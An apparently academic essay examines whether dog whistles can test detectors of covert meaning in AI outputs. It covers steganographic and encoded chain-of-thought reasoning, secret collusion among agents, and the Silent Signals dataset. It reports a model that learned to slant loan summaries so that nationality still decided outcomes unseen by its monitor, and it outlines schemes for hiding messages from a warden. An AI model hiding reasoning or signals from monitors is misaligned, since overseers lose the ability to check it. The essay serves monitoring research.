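# Dog whistles as a test of methods for detecting covert meaning in AI outputs

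## Dog whistles, steganography and the question that joins them

A dog whistle is an expression with an ordinary meaning for the public and a second, usually controversial, meaning for an in-group. The name comes from a whistle that dogs can hear but people can't. Politicians use dog whistles to please one group of voters without alarming the others, and people who post hateful material online use them to get past moderation filters. Scholars of language and politics have studied them for years, mostly a few at a time. Computer scientists have recently begun to collect them in large numbers and test whether language models, the programs behind chatbots, can recognise them.

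AI safety researchers have a related problem. To catch misbehaviour by a language model, a developer can have a monitor, which is a person or a second model, read what the first one writes. The monitor needs to understand the text at least as well as whoever will act on it. This fails if the text has a covert meaning, which is content that some intended reader can recover but that the monitor, or the public, is likely to miss. Dog whistles are a well-documented kind of covert meaning, and people have argued over them in public for decades, so they seem convenient for testing monitors. How useful the tests are depends on how closely dog whistles resemble the covert meanings that a language model might produce.

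### One word in a speech

In July 2019 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, argued in a speech in Washington that the governing class had lost its attachment to the country. The prepared text, *Senator Josh Hawley's Speech at the National Conservatism Conference* (Hawley, 2019), uses the word "cosmopolitan" twelve times, applying it to an elite, a class, an economy, an agenda and finally an "experiment" that he said it was time to end.

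Most listeners, the out-group, would take the word in its dictionary sense of worldly or well travelled. They would hear a complaint about executives and professors who care more for the world at large than for middle America, and much of the speech supports that reading. Hawley talks about trade, immigration and cheap imported goods, and he quotes academics who prefer world citizenship to patriotism, including the philosopher Martha Nussbaum.

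The in-group hears "cosmopolitan" as "Jewish". *Senator's speech an anti-Semitic dog whistle or poli-sci speak?* (Times of Israel, 2019) traced the association to "rootless cosmopolitan", an antisemitic smear that Stalin popularised, and noted that the Nazis also used the word. *ADL criticizes Missouri senator for speech* (St. Louis Jewish Light) quotes the historian and Hitler biographer Volker Ullrich, who said the word became code for Jews who insisted on their Jewish identity. A listener who knows this history and hears about an elite whose first loyalty lies abroad and "money changing on Wall Street" can infer a message the text never states.

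The speaker has deniability because he can credibly claim that he intended only the ordinary meaning. Hawley told his critics that he was using the word as Nussbaum uses it, and the conference's organiser, Yoram Hazony, pointed to a list of academic books with the word in their titles. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, found nothing outwardly antisemitic in the speech but asked Hawley to choose his words more carefully. Nussbaum declined to comment on the speech, but said that people have often applied the word to Jews to imply that they are disloyal.

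People still dispute what Hawley meant. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) opens with his speech and treats "cosmopolitan" as a standard antisemitic dog whistle. But "cosmopolitan" is also an ordinary English word, and an innocent speaker would have left much the same record and issued much the same denial. This makes it hard to build a test, because asking the speaker, the usual way to find out what someone meant, does not work here.

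It helps to classify each occurrence of a term rather than the term itself. An occurrence is a coded use if it carries the term's second meaning and an innocent use if it carries only the ordinary one. "Cosmopolitan" is an innocent use in the title of a book on ethics, but probably a coded use in a neo-Nazi newsletter. A plain word search returns both. Mendelsohn and colleagues counted racial dog whistles in a century of US Congress speeches by searching for the terms, and they say openly that they did not try to separate the two kinds of use.

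For the purposes of detection, the "in-group" is everyone who recovers the second meaning, whether they like it or not, and the out-group is everyone who takes the words at face value. This definition is also slightly odd, because the in-group then includes people like the columnist Paul Krugman, who is hardly the audience an antisemite would be addressing. Krugman caught the second meaning of Hawley's word immediately, and told any Jewish reader who wasn't scared by it to read some history. A good monitor would likewise recover the second meaning without being the intended audience.

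### Two prisoners and a warden

Steganography hides a message inside ordinary-looking material so that nobody notices it. Cryptography scrambles a message but leaves the scrambled version in plain view. Anderson points out in *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* that this is often not enough. If a soldier exchanges enciphered letters with a hostile government, the letters are incriminating even if no one can read them.

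Gustavus Simmons introduced the standard problem in steganography, the prisoners' problem, in 1983. Alice and Bob are in separate cells and want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but every letter passes through the warden, Willy, who will put them both in solitary confinement if he sees anything encrypted. So they have to hide their plan in letters that seem to be about the weather or the family. Anderson follows a convention from cryptography and assumes that Willy knows their method and lacks only a secret key.

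One of Anderson's schemes shows how a warden who knows the method can still miss the message. Alice and Bob share a key to a mathematical function that turns any sentence into a 0 or a 1, in a way that looks random to anyone without the key. Alice drafts an ordinary letter and runs the function on each sentence. If the result is not the digit she wants to send, she rewords the sentence until it is, which she will have to do for about half of them. Bob runs the same function on the finished letter to recover the digits. Ten sentences carry ten digits, enough to pick out one of 1,024 plans agreed in advance. Reading the letter closely doesn't help Willy, because the secret is in no particular word or phrase. Alice might have written "the food is dreadful" only because "the food is awful" gave a 0 when she needed a 1.

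Willy's best option may be to edit the messages instead of reading them for hidden meaning. Anderson tells of a wartime censor in the United States who changed a telegram from "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and got the reply "is father dead or deceased?" The change kept the ordinary meaning but destroyed any covert message that depended on the exact word.

### The prisoners' problem in language models

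Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Monitors read the chain of thought because it often reveals what the model is about to do. Encoded reasoning is reasoning text that the model can use but a monitor cannot read correctly. Here Alice and Bob are the same model, which writes the text and uses it a moment later, while the monitor reads the same text.

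Researchers disagree on whether "encoded reasoning" and "steganographic reasoning" mean the same thing. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) use the terms interchangeably in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) separate them in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, where encoded reasoning is illegible and makes no attempt to look innocent, while steganographic reasoning appears to be about something else. The monitor fails to follow the reasoning in both cases, which is a good argument for using one term to cover both, but the failure is at least obvious when the reasoning is illegible. According to Schulz and colleagues, nobody had observed steganographic reasoning in a production model as of September 2026.

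When more than one model is involved, the worry is collusion, which means AI agents coordinating against the interests of those they work for. (An agent is a model that acts, for instance by trading or sending messages, as well as answering questions.) In *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024), Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues define collusion as coordination that departs from the rules the system's designer intended, and call it secret when the agents communicate through hidden channels that look innocuous. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines collusion more loosely, as unwanted cooperation between AI systems, partly because it can be hard to say whether a simple trading program intends anything.

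Agents can collude without sending covert messages. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes between agents that discuss their strategy openly, agents that hide their signals, and agents that adapt to each other's behaviour without communicating. German petrol stations may be an example of the third kind. Their margins rose after they adopted pricing software, although the programs had no channel for communicating and so there would have been no messages to monitor.

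When agents do send messages, the parallel with dog whistles is close. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a message *m* as having a public meaning, Γ(*m*), and possibly a hidden payload, σ(*m*), which only the colluding agents can interpret. This would also work as a definition of a dog whistle, with the public understanding only Γ(*m*) and the in-group also understanding σ(*m*).

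### How far the likeness goes

| | Dog whistle | Steganography |
|---|---|---|
| Who produces the text | Speaker | Sender (Alice, or a model) |
| Who recovers the second meaning | In-group | Receiver (Bob, another agent, or the same model later) |
| Who reads the same text and misses it | Out-group | Monitor (Willy, or whoever checks the model's output) |
| What protects the writer | The words have an ordinary meaning | The text shows no sign of a message |

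The out-group is a poor match for the monitor, because Willy's job is to look for codes and most people who listen to a political speech are not looking for any. A content moderator or a suspicious journalist would be a closer match.

One larger difference is that a dog whistle usually carries very little information. A speaker can use "cosmopolitan" to tell the in-group which people are meant, and perhaps to signal that the speaker belongs to it, but not to arrange a meeting at the north gate at ten. Alice could arrange that in her letter if she wrote enough sentences. So a detector that does well on dog whistles has been shown to work only on messages close to the minimum size, such as a single hint or a yes-or-no signal, and not on a long message spread thinly over many innocent-looking choices.

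The code of a dog whistle is also public. A public code is one that any sufficiently informed reader can decode without a secret key. Mendelsohn and colleagues could compile a glossary of 340 dog whistles from academic papers, journalism, blogs and wikis precisely because outsiders had already worked them out. A private code is one that only those who share a key, a convention or a training history can decode, and no amount of general reading will help with it. The line moves over time, of course. Every public code was once known to fewer people, and in-groups drop terms and invent new ones as the public catches on. (Anderson's paper introduces "public-key steganography", which despite its name produces a private code: anyone who has Bob's public key can write to him, but only Bob can read the result.)

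Steganography and dog whistles also differ in what a reader needs to decode them. Alice's function gives the same digit for the same sentence, regardless of the writer or occasion. Decoding a dog whistle requires knowing who is speaking, to whom, and what people like the speaker have meant by the word before. No theorist thinks the word alone is enough, though they disagree about how this social knowledge works.

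This difference is less clear in language models. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes how Motwani and colleagues had one model try to pass a secret to another while an overseer watched. The models succeeded considerably more often when they shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. That knowledge served partly as a key, and it is also roughly what an in-group shares. Two copies of one model share a great deal of background without having agreed on anything.

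### "Dog-whistling" in AI safety

Some people in the field already use the term "dog-whistling". Artem Karpov applies it to some of the results in his survey of experiments on hidden messages in language models, posted to an online forum, and explicitly separates them from steganography. One of these results comes from *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which trained a model to summarise loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then to decide on the loan from the summary alone. The model learned to slant its summaries so that nationality still determined the decision, and a monitor checking for mentions of nationality found none.

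Farquhar and colleagues call this steganography. Karpov objects that the summary passes on a single bit of information, and that the model deciding on the loan needs no decoding procedure because an unfavourable summary reads as unfavourable. He considers such cases less dangerous for that reason, since an overseer can feed altered summaries to the same model and see how the slant affects its decisions. This would be much harder if decoding the message required a secret key.

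The loan summary only partly fits the definition of a dog whistle given at the top. It has an ordinary meaning, and it is deniable because every sentence can be defended as a fair remark about someone's finances. But no community ever settled on the code, and no glossary would list it. Karpov's label is still probably the more useful one for somebody choosing a detector, because it directs attention to tone and emphasis. A search for patterns in letters or spacing would find nothing. Elsewhere, he conjectures that a monitor with the same associations as the agent might recognise such a phrase and let it through.

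### Right alarms, missed cases and rare events

Recall is the share of real cases that a detector catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are right. The base rate is how common real cases are in the material, and people who report recall and precision often leave it out.

Suppose 10,000 posts contain the word "cosmopolitan" and 100 of them are coded uses, a base rate of 1%. A detector flags 90 of the 100, so its recall is 90%. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 innocent uses, which makes 495 false alarms. Only 90 of its 585 flags are correct, so its precision is about 15%.

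To get enough examples, a researcher might run the same detector on a test set of 10,000 posts in which half are coded uses. It would catch 4,500 of the 5,000 coded uses and raise 250 false alarms. Recall would still be 90%, but precision would rise to 95%, even though the detector hasn't changed.

For model outputs, the shift is probably large and in the opposite direction. If one output in 10,000 had a covert meaning, this detector would catch 90 of the 100 cases in a million outputs and raise 49,995 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in 500 would be correct. The detector might still be useful as a first filter if a more accurate method could check the flagged outputs using few resources, but its 95% precision on a balanced set of dog whistles would be a very misleading guide to its precision on model outputs.

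### What success with dog whistles could prove

If a detector catches dog whistles well, is there any reason to expect it to catch covert meaning in a language model's outputs?

There is some reason to think that dog whistles can test methods for detecting covert meaning in AI outputs. Detecting dog whistles and detecting steganography both require telling coded uses from innocent ones when the words are identical, so the detector has to work out what a better-informed reader would get from the text. A model could also borrow a code that people already use, since it was trained on a great deal of writing that uses and explains such codes. In that case the two tasks are nearly the same.

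However, a detector can do well on dog whistles because its training data included explanations of them. It can recognise "cosmopolitan" as anyone with a glossary could, but this doesn't help it with Alice's letter. The classical theory of steganography offers a different method, which is to compare her letter with a large sample of innocent ones and look for statistical differences. Anwar and colleagues argue that this method does not carry over to a model's reasoning, because nobody can assemble a sample of innocent reasoning without first being able to recognise reasoning that contains hidden messages. They propose instead to measure the "steganographic gap", which is how much more a text helps a reader who may know the code than a similar reader who does not.

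Failure on dog whistles may be more informative than success. If a monitor misses a public code that journalists have been explaining for years, there is little reason to trust it to catch a hint that two models have worked out between themselves. But it could still catch some kinds of steganography, since a program with no grasp of politics might notice strange spacing in a document.

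## Deciding what counts as covert meaning

Testers must decide which texts are positive cases before they can calculate precision or recall. This is difficult for dog whistles because researchers disagree about what makes something a dog whistle. Some think speakers send a signal about themselves. Others think speakers needn't send anything, since listeners fill in the second meaning from what they already believe. Testers who follow different views will label different texts as positive cases.

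### Signalling a persona

Henderson and McCready argue in *Signaling without Saying* that dog whistles mainly carry social meaning, which is what listeners learn about a speaker from the way he talks. A type I dog whistle signals only a persona, the kind of person the speaker presents himself as. Everyone gets the same message, but the in-group also recognises the persona. With a type II dog whistle, the in-group recognises the persona and then takes the message itself to mean something more.

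McCready (2020), in *Dogwhistles, Trust and Ideology*, gives an example of each type. In 2016 Jill Stein, the Green Party's candidate for US president, answered a question about vaccines by complaining of agencies tied to "big pharma". Everyone understands the phrase to mean large drug companies, but it is most common among people who distrust vaccines. Many people online accused Stein of distrusting vaccines too, although she had said she thought they work. McCready counts this as type I. The type II example is a 2014 remark by the Republican congressman Paul Ryan, who described a "tailspin of culture" in "our inner cities", with generations of men not working. Some listeners took "inner cities" to refer to a place, and others to African American neighbourhoods in particular.

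McCready models the listener with Bayes' rule. The listener has some idea of how likely each persona *p* is, written P(*p*), and of how often a person like that would use the message *m*, written P(*m* | *p*). After the message, the listener's belief in each persona is proportional to the product of the two:

P(*p* | *m*) ∝ P(*p*) × P(*m* | *p*)

For "big pharma" McCready uses four personas, which combine a view on vaccines with a view on big business. Suppose that two listeners start by thinking all four equally likely, and that only one of them knows who tends to use the phrase. With invented numbers, their beliefs might change like this:

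| Speaker's persona | Informed listener: how often such a person says "big pharma" | Informed listener: belief afterwards | Uninformed listener: how often such a person says "big pharma" | Uninformed listener: belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against vaccines, against big business | 30% | 60% | 20% | 50% |
| Against vaccines, for big business | 10% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| For vaccines, against big business | 10% | 20% | 20% | 50% |
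| For vaccines, for big business | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The informed listener now thinks it 80% likely that the speaker opposes vaccines. The uninformed listener has learned that the speaker dislikes big business, but still thinks it only 50% likely that the speaker opposes vaccines.

The model also explains why a speaker would use a dog whistle. He gains from listeners who like the persona they assign to him and loses from those who dislike it. Suppose the informed listener gives him +1 for opposing vaccines and the uninformed listener gives him −1, each multiplied by how likely that listener thinks it is that he opposes them. (This leaves out the speaker's own preferences, which McCready also counts.) "Big pharma" then scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, "large drug companies" scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and an open attack on vaccines scores 1 − 1 = 0. However, if a third listener knows the phrase and dislikes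 the people who use it, "big pharma" loses another 0.8 and "large drug companies" another 0.5, so both score −0.5.

With a type II dog whistle, the listener must also use the speaker's likely views to infer what the phrase means. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a politician holds racially resentful views, and that politicians who do would say "inner city" 40% of the time when discussing work, while others would say it 10% of the time. Hearing the phrase raises the listener's estimate to 50%. If resentful speakers use it to mean Black neighbourhoods 90% of the time and others do so 10% of the time, the chance that this speaker meant Black neighbourhoods is also 50%. In a city planner's report, where the listener might start from 1%, that chance is only 13%. So a tester who removes the speaker's name and the venue before giving the sentence to annotators removes much of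 the information they need to interpret it.

Annotators can easily miss Type I cases. An annotator told to look for a hidden message in Stein's sentence will find none and mark it innocent. To catch these cases, annotators would need to be told to consider what an informed reader learns about the writer. Mendelsohn and colleagues labeled the terms in their glossary by type, so a tester who uses the glossary can at least report results for each type separately.

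McCready also points out that nobody needs a dog whistle when only the in-group is listening. A post in a closed extremist forum can still use a term in its coded sense, but its writer had no need to hide that meaning, so the post may be a poor guide to how people write when they have to get past a monitor.

### Conclusions the listener draws

Khoo (2017), in *Code words in political discourse*, thinks that code words have no second meaning. Suppose a politician says that a food stamp programme will mainly benefit people in the inner city. Some listeners already believe that the inner city is mostly home to poor African Americans. They combine that belief with the politician's statement and conclude that the programme will mainly benefit poor African Americans. The Philosophers' Magazine gives a simpler example, in which people who know that it was raining hear that John went out without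 an umbrella and conclude that he got wet.

Khoo supports this by testing "inner city" for a second meaning and finding none. "Funny" has two meanings, so a man can be funny without being humorous. If "inner city" also had a racial meaning, a pastor who lives and works in the suburbs could be an "inner city pastor", but Khoo hears that as a contradiction. Race doesn't seem to be part of the background meaning either, since "inner city families, most of whom are white" may be false but isn't contradictory.

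On this account, the politician doesn't have to intend anything. Listeners who hold the stereotype would draw the same conclusion even if he didn't know about it.

McCready objects that the wording matters more than Khoo's theory allows. "Downtown neighborhoods" refers to much the same places as "inner city" but doesn't have the same effect. Khoo had anticipated something like this. People can believe something about a place under one description but not under another, and some of the relevant beliefs are about the phrase itself. For example, George W. Bush once spoke of "wonder-working power", a phrase from a hymn, and a listener who recognised it might infer that he was an evangelical Christian. Once beliefs about phrases are included, the two theories are fairly close, and *Dogwhistles as Inferences in Interaction* (Breitholtz and Cooper, 2021) combines ideas from both.

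They still lead to different labels. A tester who follows Khoo has to specify the reader before labelling a sentence, because the same words are a positive case only for an audience that holds the stereotype. This makes it harder to compile a list of terms, but it suits language models, because two models with different training may draw different conclusions from the same text. A tester can check this by giving the text to both.

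### Noticed and unnoticed, meant and unmeant

In *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language*, Saul (2018) divides dog whistles by whether the target audience recognises them and whether the speaker intends them.

An overt dog whistle is a coded message that the in-group recognises. Saul's examples include Bush's line from the hymn and his habit of declaring his opposition to *Dred Scott*, the 1857 Supreme Court decision that no Black person could be a US citizen. Most viewers were baffled that he thought this needed saying. But opponents of abortion often discuss *Dred Scott* as a parallel to *Roe v. Wade*, so they could take him to be saying he was on their side.

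A covert dog whistle, in Saul's sense, works on people who don't notice it. The best-known case is a 1988 television advertisement for George H. W. Bush about Willie Horton, who had attacked a couple while on release from a prison in Massachusetts, where Bush's opponent was governor. The advertisement didn't mention race but showed a photograph of Horton, who was Black. Saul draws on research by the political scientist Tali Mendelberg to argue that the advertisement made racial attitudes influence viewers' choice of candidate more, without their realising it. She also argues that this effect began to fade once Jesse Jackson called the advertisement racist.

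Confusingly, Saul would call the covert meaning that a monitor looks for "overt", because the intended reader recognises it. *Dogwhistles* (Oxford University Press, 2024) uses a clearer term, "overt code dogwhistle". Saul's covert kind contains no particular message for a reader to recover. The loan summaries that Farquhar and colleagues' model learned to slant may be closer to this kind, since the model that decided on the loan had nothing to decode. A tester who counts only hidden messages as positive cases would have to label those summaries as free of covert meaning.

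Saul thinks both kinds can be unintentional. A left-wing candidate who hears a rival condemn the Dred Scott decision might condemn it too, for fear of seeming to support slavery, and so signal that she opposes abortion when she doesn't. Reporters did something similar when they repeatedly replayed the Horton advertisement in stories about crime and negative campaigning. The advertisement had run only briefly in a small area, and most people saw it through this coverage. Saul calls such repetitions "amplifier dogwhistles". A language model that repeats a loaded phrase because it was common in the training data could similarly be an amplifier.

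### When a denial is credible

Ryan told his critics that his remarks had nothing to do with race. McCready has a test for whether a denial like this is coherent. Someone who calls Angela Merkel a "kraut" can't sensibly add that he has nothing against Germans, because hostility is part of what the word means, but someone who mentions that a friend is on welfare can sensibly add that he has nothing against social programmes. The test is a convenient way to keep plain slurs out of a test set, but it doesn't identify dog whistles, since innocent sentences pass it too. Fus-Holmedal (2025), in *Linguistic Plausible Deniability*, suggests that generic stereotypes also give speakers this kind of deniability.

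A coherent denial can still be hard to believe. Mazzarella (2021), in *I didn't mean to suggest anything like that!*, argues that a denial makes the listener reconstruct the context of the original remark, and that its plausibility depends mainly on cognitive utility, which is roughly how useful the remark would have been to a listener in the reconstructed context. Hawley's denial is fairly plausible by that standard, because the ordinary meaning of "cosmopolitan" is relevant to his complaint about academics who prefer world citizenship. Bush would have had more trouble denying a covert meaning in his Dred Scott remark, since hardly anyone needed to hear that a modern president opposed slavery.

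Even an unbelievable denial can be useful to the speaker. Berstler's *Non-Epistemic Deniability* adapts an example from the philosopher Elisabeth Camp in which a white estate agent suggests to a Black couple that they might be more comfortable in a "more transitional neighborhood". The husband, Dan, asks whether that is because they are Black, and she says it has nothing to do with it. Dan doesn't believe her, but she is still better off than if she had openly said that their race was the reason.

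Alexander Dinges and Julia Zakkou, whose theory Berstler sets out, explain this by saying that she has deniability if, after her denial, Dan is not justified in treating the insult as a reason for some particular action. Peet (2024), in *The Puzzle of Plausible Deniability*, instead proposes that an obvious message can remain deniable because the listener is justified in being nearly certain of it but still doesn't know it. Similarly, someone with one ticket in a huge lottery can be nearly certain before the draw that it will lose, but doesn't know that it will.

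Dinges and Zakkou's version has the practical advantage of tying deniability to an action. A developer needs much less evidence to send a model's output to a human reviewer than to withdraw the model, so a suspicious output could be deniable for the purpose of withdrawal but not for the purpose of review. A tester should therefore say which action a positive label is meant to justify.

Denials also have limits. *Sounds of silence or are we responsible for what we avoid saying* (Blog of the APA, 2017) warns that if even the remotest alternative reading could support a denial, insinuation would be a "get out of jail free" card. Camp argues in *Just saying, just kidding* that listeners can hold a speaker to an unstated message if every reasonable interpretation of the words commits the speaker to it.

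Dinges and Zakkou think a statement isn't deniable if everyone knows what the speaker meant. They would attribute most apparent exceptions to the listener's uncertainty, or to practical obstacles such as needing the speaker's goodwill. Berstler thinks such a statement can be deniable, because social rules sometimes forbid people to act on what they all know. Suppose everyone in an office knows that Mark and Coraline are having an affair, but nobody may mention it. When Mark asks how to improve relations among the staff, Alejandro mutters that the office needs fewer extracurricular activities. Mark can't object without acknowledging that people know about the affair. The law can give similar protection. In *Bronston v. United States*, a witness under oath who was asked about Swiss bank accounts replied that his company had once had one, but didn't mention that he had had one himself. The answer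 was misleading, but it was not perjury, because he had asserted nothing false.

Berstler's argument seems right to me about offices and courts, but it matters less for monitoring.

A monitor can flag a remark without embarrassing anyone, so politeness is no reason to leave it unflagged. If the monitor detects a remark's second meaning as well as everyone else does, that meaning isn't covert. Annotators should record separately whether a reader would miss the second meaning and whether the writer could deny it.

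A letter can decode to a message that its writer didn't intend. If every string of ten digits stands for some escape plan in the code Alice uses to write to Bob, then every ten-sentence letter decodes to a plan, even a letter from a prisoner who has never heard of the code. Willy could therefore steal the key, decode a plan from Alice's letter, and still be unable to prove from the letter alone that she had sent one.

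### Whether the writer has to mean it

The accounts give roughly these verdicts on four of the cases above:

| Case | Persona signalling | Khoo | Saul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush uses a line from a hymn | Positive, type I | Positive for listeners who link the phrase with evangelicals | Positive, overt and intentional |
| A candidate condemns Dred Scott without knowing what it signals | Doubtful: listeners infer a persona she never chose | Positive for listeners who draw the conclusion | Positive, overt and unintentional |
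| Reporters replay the Horton advertisement | Doubtful: they reveal little about themselves | Positive for viewers who draw the conclusion | Positive, covert and unintentional |
| A critic writes that "inner city" is a racial code | Negative | Negative | Negative, and may weaken the code |

Requiring intent would turn the two middle rows into negatives. That is reasonable if the purpose is to blame someone, but it is a bad rule for a content filter, since the replayed advertisement affected viewers whatever the reporters intended. Anne Quaranto takes a middle position. According to Downes, she holds that a dog whistle can be unintentional, but only where speaker and hearer share an established usage that they learned from others.

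A tester can't settle whether a model intended a covert meaning by asking it, because a model that hides things in its outputs could hide them in its answer too. People also lie about what they meant, but investigators can look for other evidence. Saul thinks there is ample evidence that the Bush campaign used the Horton advertisement deliberately.

A developer can also check what the training rewarded and run the model again under different conditions. If a suspicious phrase appears only when the recipient could use it, the phrase probably serves some purpose, whether or not "intent" is the right word for it. An experimenter who told the model to hide a message knows that he asked for a code, but he still has to check that the model produced one. So intent is worth recording when there is evidence of it, but it is a poor requirement for a positive label.

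### Quoting and criticising a code

A journalist who explains why "cosmopolitan" alarms Jewish readers has to use the word. This use is easy to rule out as a dog whistle on the persona account, because the journalist presents himself as an opponent of the people who use the code. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) sets aside related cases, in which a speaker uses a term with its coded meaning but without aiming to discriminate against anyone.

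Under Khoo's theory, quotation is also harmless, as long as readers are drawing conclusions from what the writer asserts. But he admits that the evidence doesn't rule out a cruder mechanism, in which the words "inner city" bring race to mind. In that case, a politician who accused his colleagues of using "inner city" to scare voters might trigger the same prejudice himself.

For dog whistles, the best policy is probably not to flag quotation or criticism. Language models explain codes when users ask about them, and a detector that flagged every explanation would be little better than a word search. This policy fails for steganography, because a sender can hide a message in a quotation as easily as in their own sentences, and a monitor that skipped quotations would miss it.

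### Whether an effect on readers is enough

A tester could ignore intent and count any text that affects its readers in a way they don't notice. This would include Saul's covert dog whistles, but also much else, including many ordinary speeches about the budget. Saul describes a study in which an advertisement about wasteful government spending made racial attitudes matter more to viewers' choice of candidate, even when its pictures had nothing to do with race. Saul also observes that people are constantly influenced by things they don't notice, such as the music in a commercial or where a shop puts its socks.

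A workable rule is to label a model's output as having covert meaning if it changes what some reader believes or does in a way that the monitor, having read the same text, would not have predicted. This covers both a coded instruction to another agent and the slanted loan summaries, which contain no hidden sentence. The rule doesn't depend on the writer's stated intent. It is also easier to apply when the readers are models rather than voters, because an experimenter can give the same model many versions of a text and compare what it does.

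A drawback of this rule is that the label depends on the monitor. If a new monitor detects a hint that the old one missed, the same text changes from a positive case to a negative one. Testers who label a test set this way need to record which monitor and recipient they had in mind, and recheck the labels when either changes.

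## Building a test set of coded and innocent uses

Testers need examples of coded and innocent uses, with labels they have reason to trust. They can't rely on speakers to label their own uses, so they depend largely on coded meanings that outsiders have already identified. Much of this work in English starts from one list.

### The glossary

Mendelsohn and colleagues began with academic papers, but scholars tend to discuss the same few examples, so they also used news coverage of political campaigns, articles exposing the slang of hateful forums, and wikis, including RationalWiki's pages on the alt-right and on code words. Their 340 entries cover more than 1,000 surface forms, which are the variants and closely related phrases a text might use for a term.

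Each entry has labels for register, persona and type. The register is formal for the 193 terms that started offline or that a mainstream politician might use, and informal for the 147 that started on the internet and would sound out of place in a speech. Among the personas, the racist, transphobic and antisemitic ones have more than 70 entries each and make up almost two-thirds of the glossary, while only five entries signal opposition to vaccines. The type depends on what the term does:

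| What the term does | Example | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Names a group through a stereotype | "cosmopolitan" | 64 |
| Describes a group less directly through a stereotype | "inner city" | 34 |
| Replaces a group's name with an arbitrary or similar-sounding word | "Skype" | 27 |
| Uses a person or institution to stand for a group | "George Soros" | 10 |
| Names a policy | "law and order" | 41 |
| Names a value | "sex-based rights" | 37 |
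| Names some other concept, or makes an in-group joke | "New World Order" | 40 |
| Signals only a persona (type I) | triple parentheses | 87 |

The entry for "sex-based rights" gives the in-group meaning as "Trans people threaten cis women's rights" (cis women are women who are not trans). Its labels are formal, transphobic and value. The explanation comes from a blog post by David Allsopp, who compares the phrase to "family values" and calls it a code word for bigotry. The example is a June 2020 tweet in which the novelist J. K. Rowling objected to left-wing demands that women give up these rights.

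Allsopp is plainly hostile to the people whose language he explains, and someone who uses the phrase to name a legal position would presumably reject his explanation. The whole glossary has this problem. Mendelsohn and colleagues say they are outsiders to nearly all the groups they cover and oppose many of them. They would have liked members of those groups to check the entries, but members have little reason to help, since explaining a code makes it less useful.

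The entries also describe terms rather than individual uses of them. The glossary lists "bankers" and "the Federal Reserve" as antisemitic codes, although most people who mention them are talking about finance.

### From seven million matches to 16,550 examples

In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Julia Kruk and colleagues tried to separate coded from innocent uses on a large scale. They searched for the glossary's surface forms in Reddit comments from 45 controversial forums and in speeches to the US Congress since 1900. They kept the Reddit posts whole but cut the speeches down to three-sentence excerpts. This gave them about 6 million matches from Reddit and 1.1 million from Congress, with coded and innocent uses mixed together.

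They needed a way of sorting the matches, so two members of the team labelled 124 examples by hand, covering 13 terms, and tried several language models on them. Each prompt contained a definition of a dog whistle, one term, its coded meaning and about ten sentences that used the term. The model had to say which sentences used it in the coded sense, and why. A model may answer the same question differently each time, so the team asked several times and dropped any sentence on which the answers disagreed. (Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, would have made them more consistent, but it cost up to ten points of precision.)

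GPT-4, a model from OpenAI, did best. The team then drew about 100,000 matches at random, had GPT-4 classify each one three times, and kept those it labeled coded every time. These 16,550 examples make up the Silent Signals dataset. They cover 298 terms, and about 80% are from Reddit.

The sample was not quite random, because the team treated a few very common words differently. They took fewer examples of "based" and "single" from Reddit, and they left "based", "single", "XX" and "federal reserve" out of the Congress sample because a first look had found no coded uses. This saved a lot of computing, but a monitor run on real text would have to handle the innocent uses that the team avoided.

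### How often GPT-4 was wrong

On the small hand-labelled set, GPT-4 was right about 95.7% of the examples it called coded. The team then checked 400 examples from the finished dataset by hand and found that only 85.3% were correctly labelled as coded, so about 59 were wrong.

In roughly 16 of the 59 cases, the writer used the term as a code, but with a different meaning from the one in the glossary. For example, the glossary lists "terrorist" as an Islamophobic dog whistle, but one Reddit user applied it to liberals who support gay and transgender rights, in a complaint about a Ninja Turtles film. Counting these cases as correct raises precision to 89.4%. Most of the other 42 or so were what Kruk and colleagues call referential speech, which carries the coded meaning but isn't meant to discriminate.

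The drop in GPT-4's precision from 95.7% to 85.3% could be due entirely to a lower share of coded uses in the larger sample, even if that sample was no harder. Suppose half of the small set were coded uses. GPT-4 must then have been about 22 times as likely to flag a coded use as an innocent one. With the same ratio, its precision on the 100,000 matches would be 85.3% if about 21% of them were coded.

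On the same assumption, the 100,000 matches contained about 20,700 coded uses, and GPT-4 found about 14,100 of them. The other 6,600 would be among the 83,450 matches that the team set aside. Nobody has labelled those matches, so the real number could be quite different, but the estimate is a good reason not to use them as innocent examples without checking them.

Recall measured on Silent Signals can be misleading. A coded use entered the dataset only if GPT-4 recognised it three times, so the dataset contains none of the coded uses that GPT-4 missed. A new detector could find every example and still miss all the kinds of coded use that GPT-4 misses.

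### Innocent uses of the same word

If a test set pairs coded posts with posts on unrelated subjects, a detector can do well just by matching words. Kruk and colleagues built a second small set that partly has this problem. It has 50 coded examples and 50 negative ones, but only half of the negative ones contain a glossary term. A program that flagged every glossary term would catch all 50 coded uses and raise 25 false alarms, so it would be right 75% of the time without distinguishing coded uses from innocent ones. If all 50 negative examples had contained a term, its accuracy would have been 50%.

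The innocent examples should also come from the same places as the coded ones. If the coded uses of "cosmopolitan" come from an extremist forum and the innocent ones from a travel magazine, a detector can learn to recognise the forum. It is better to look for innocent uses in the same forum than to remove the source, which would also fix the problem but would take away evidence that readers need. Silent Signals makes this matching possible because it keeps the date and forum of each Reddit post and the speaker and party for each speech.

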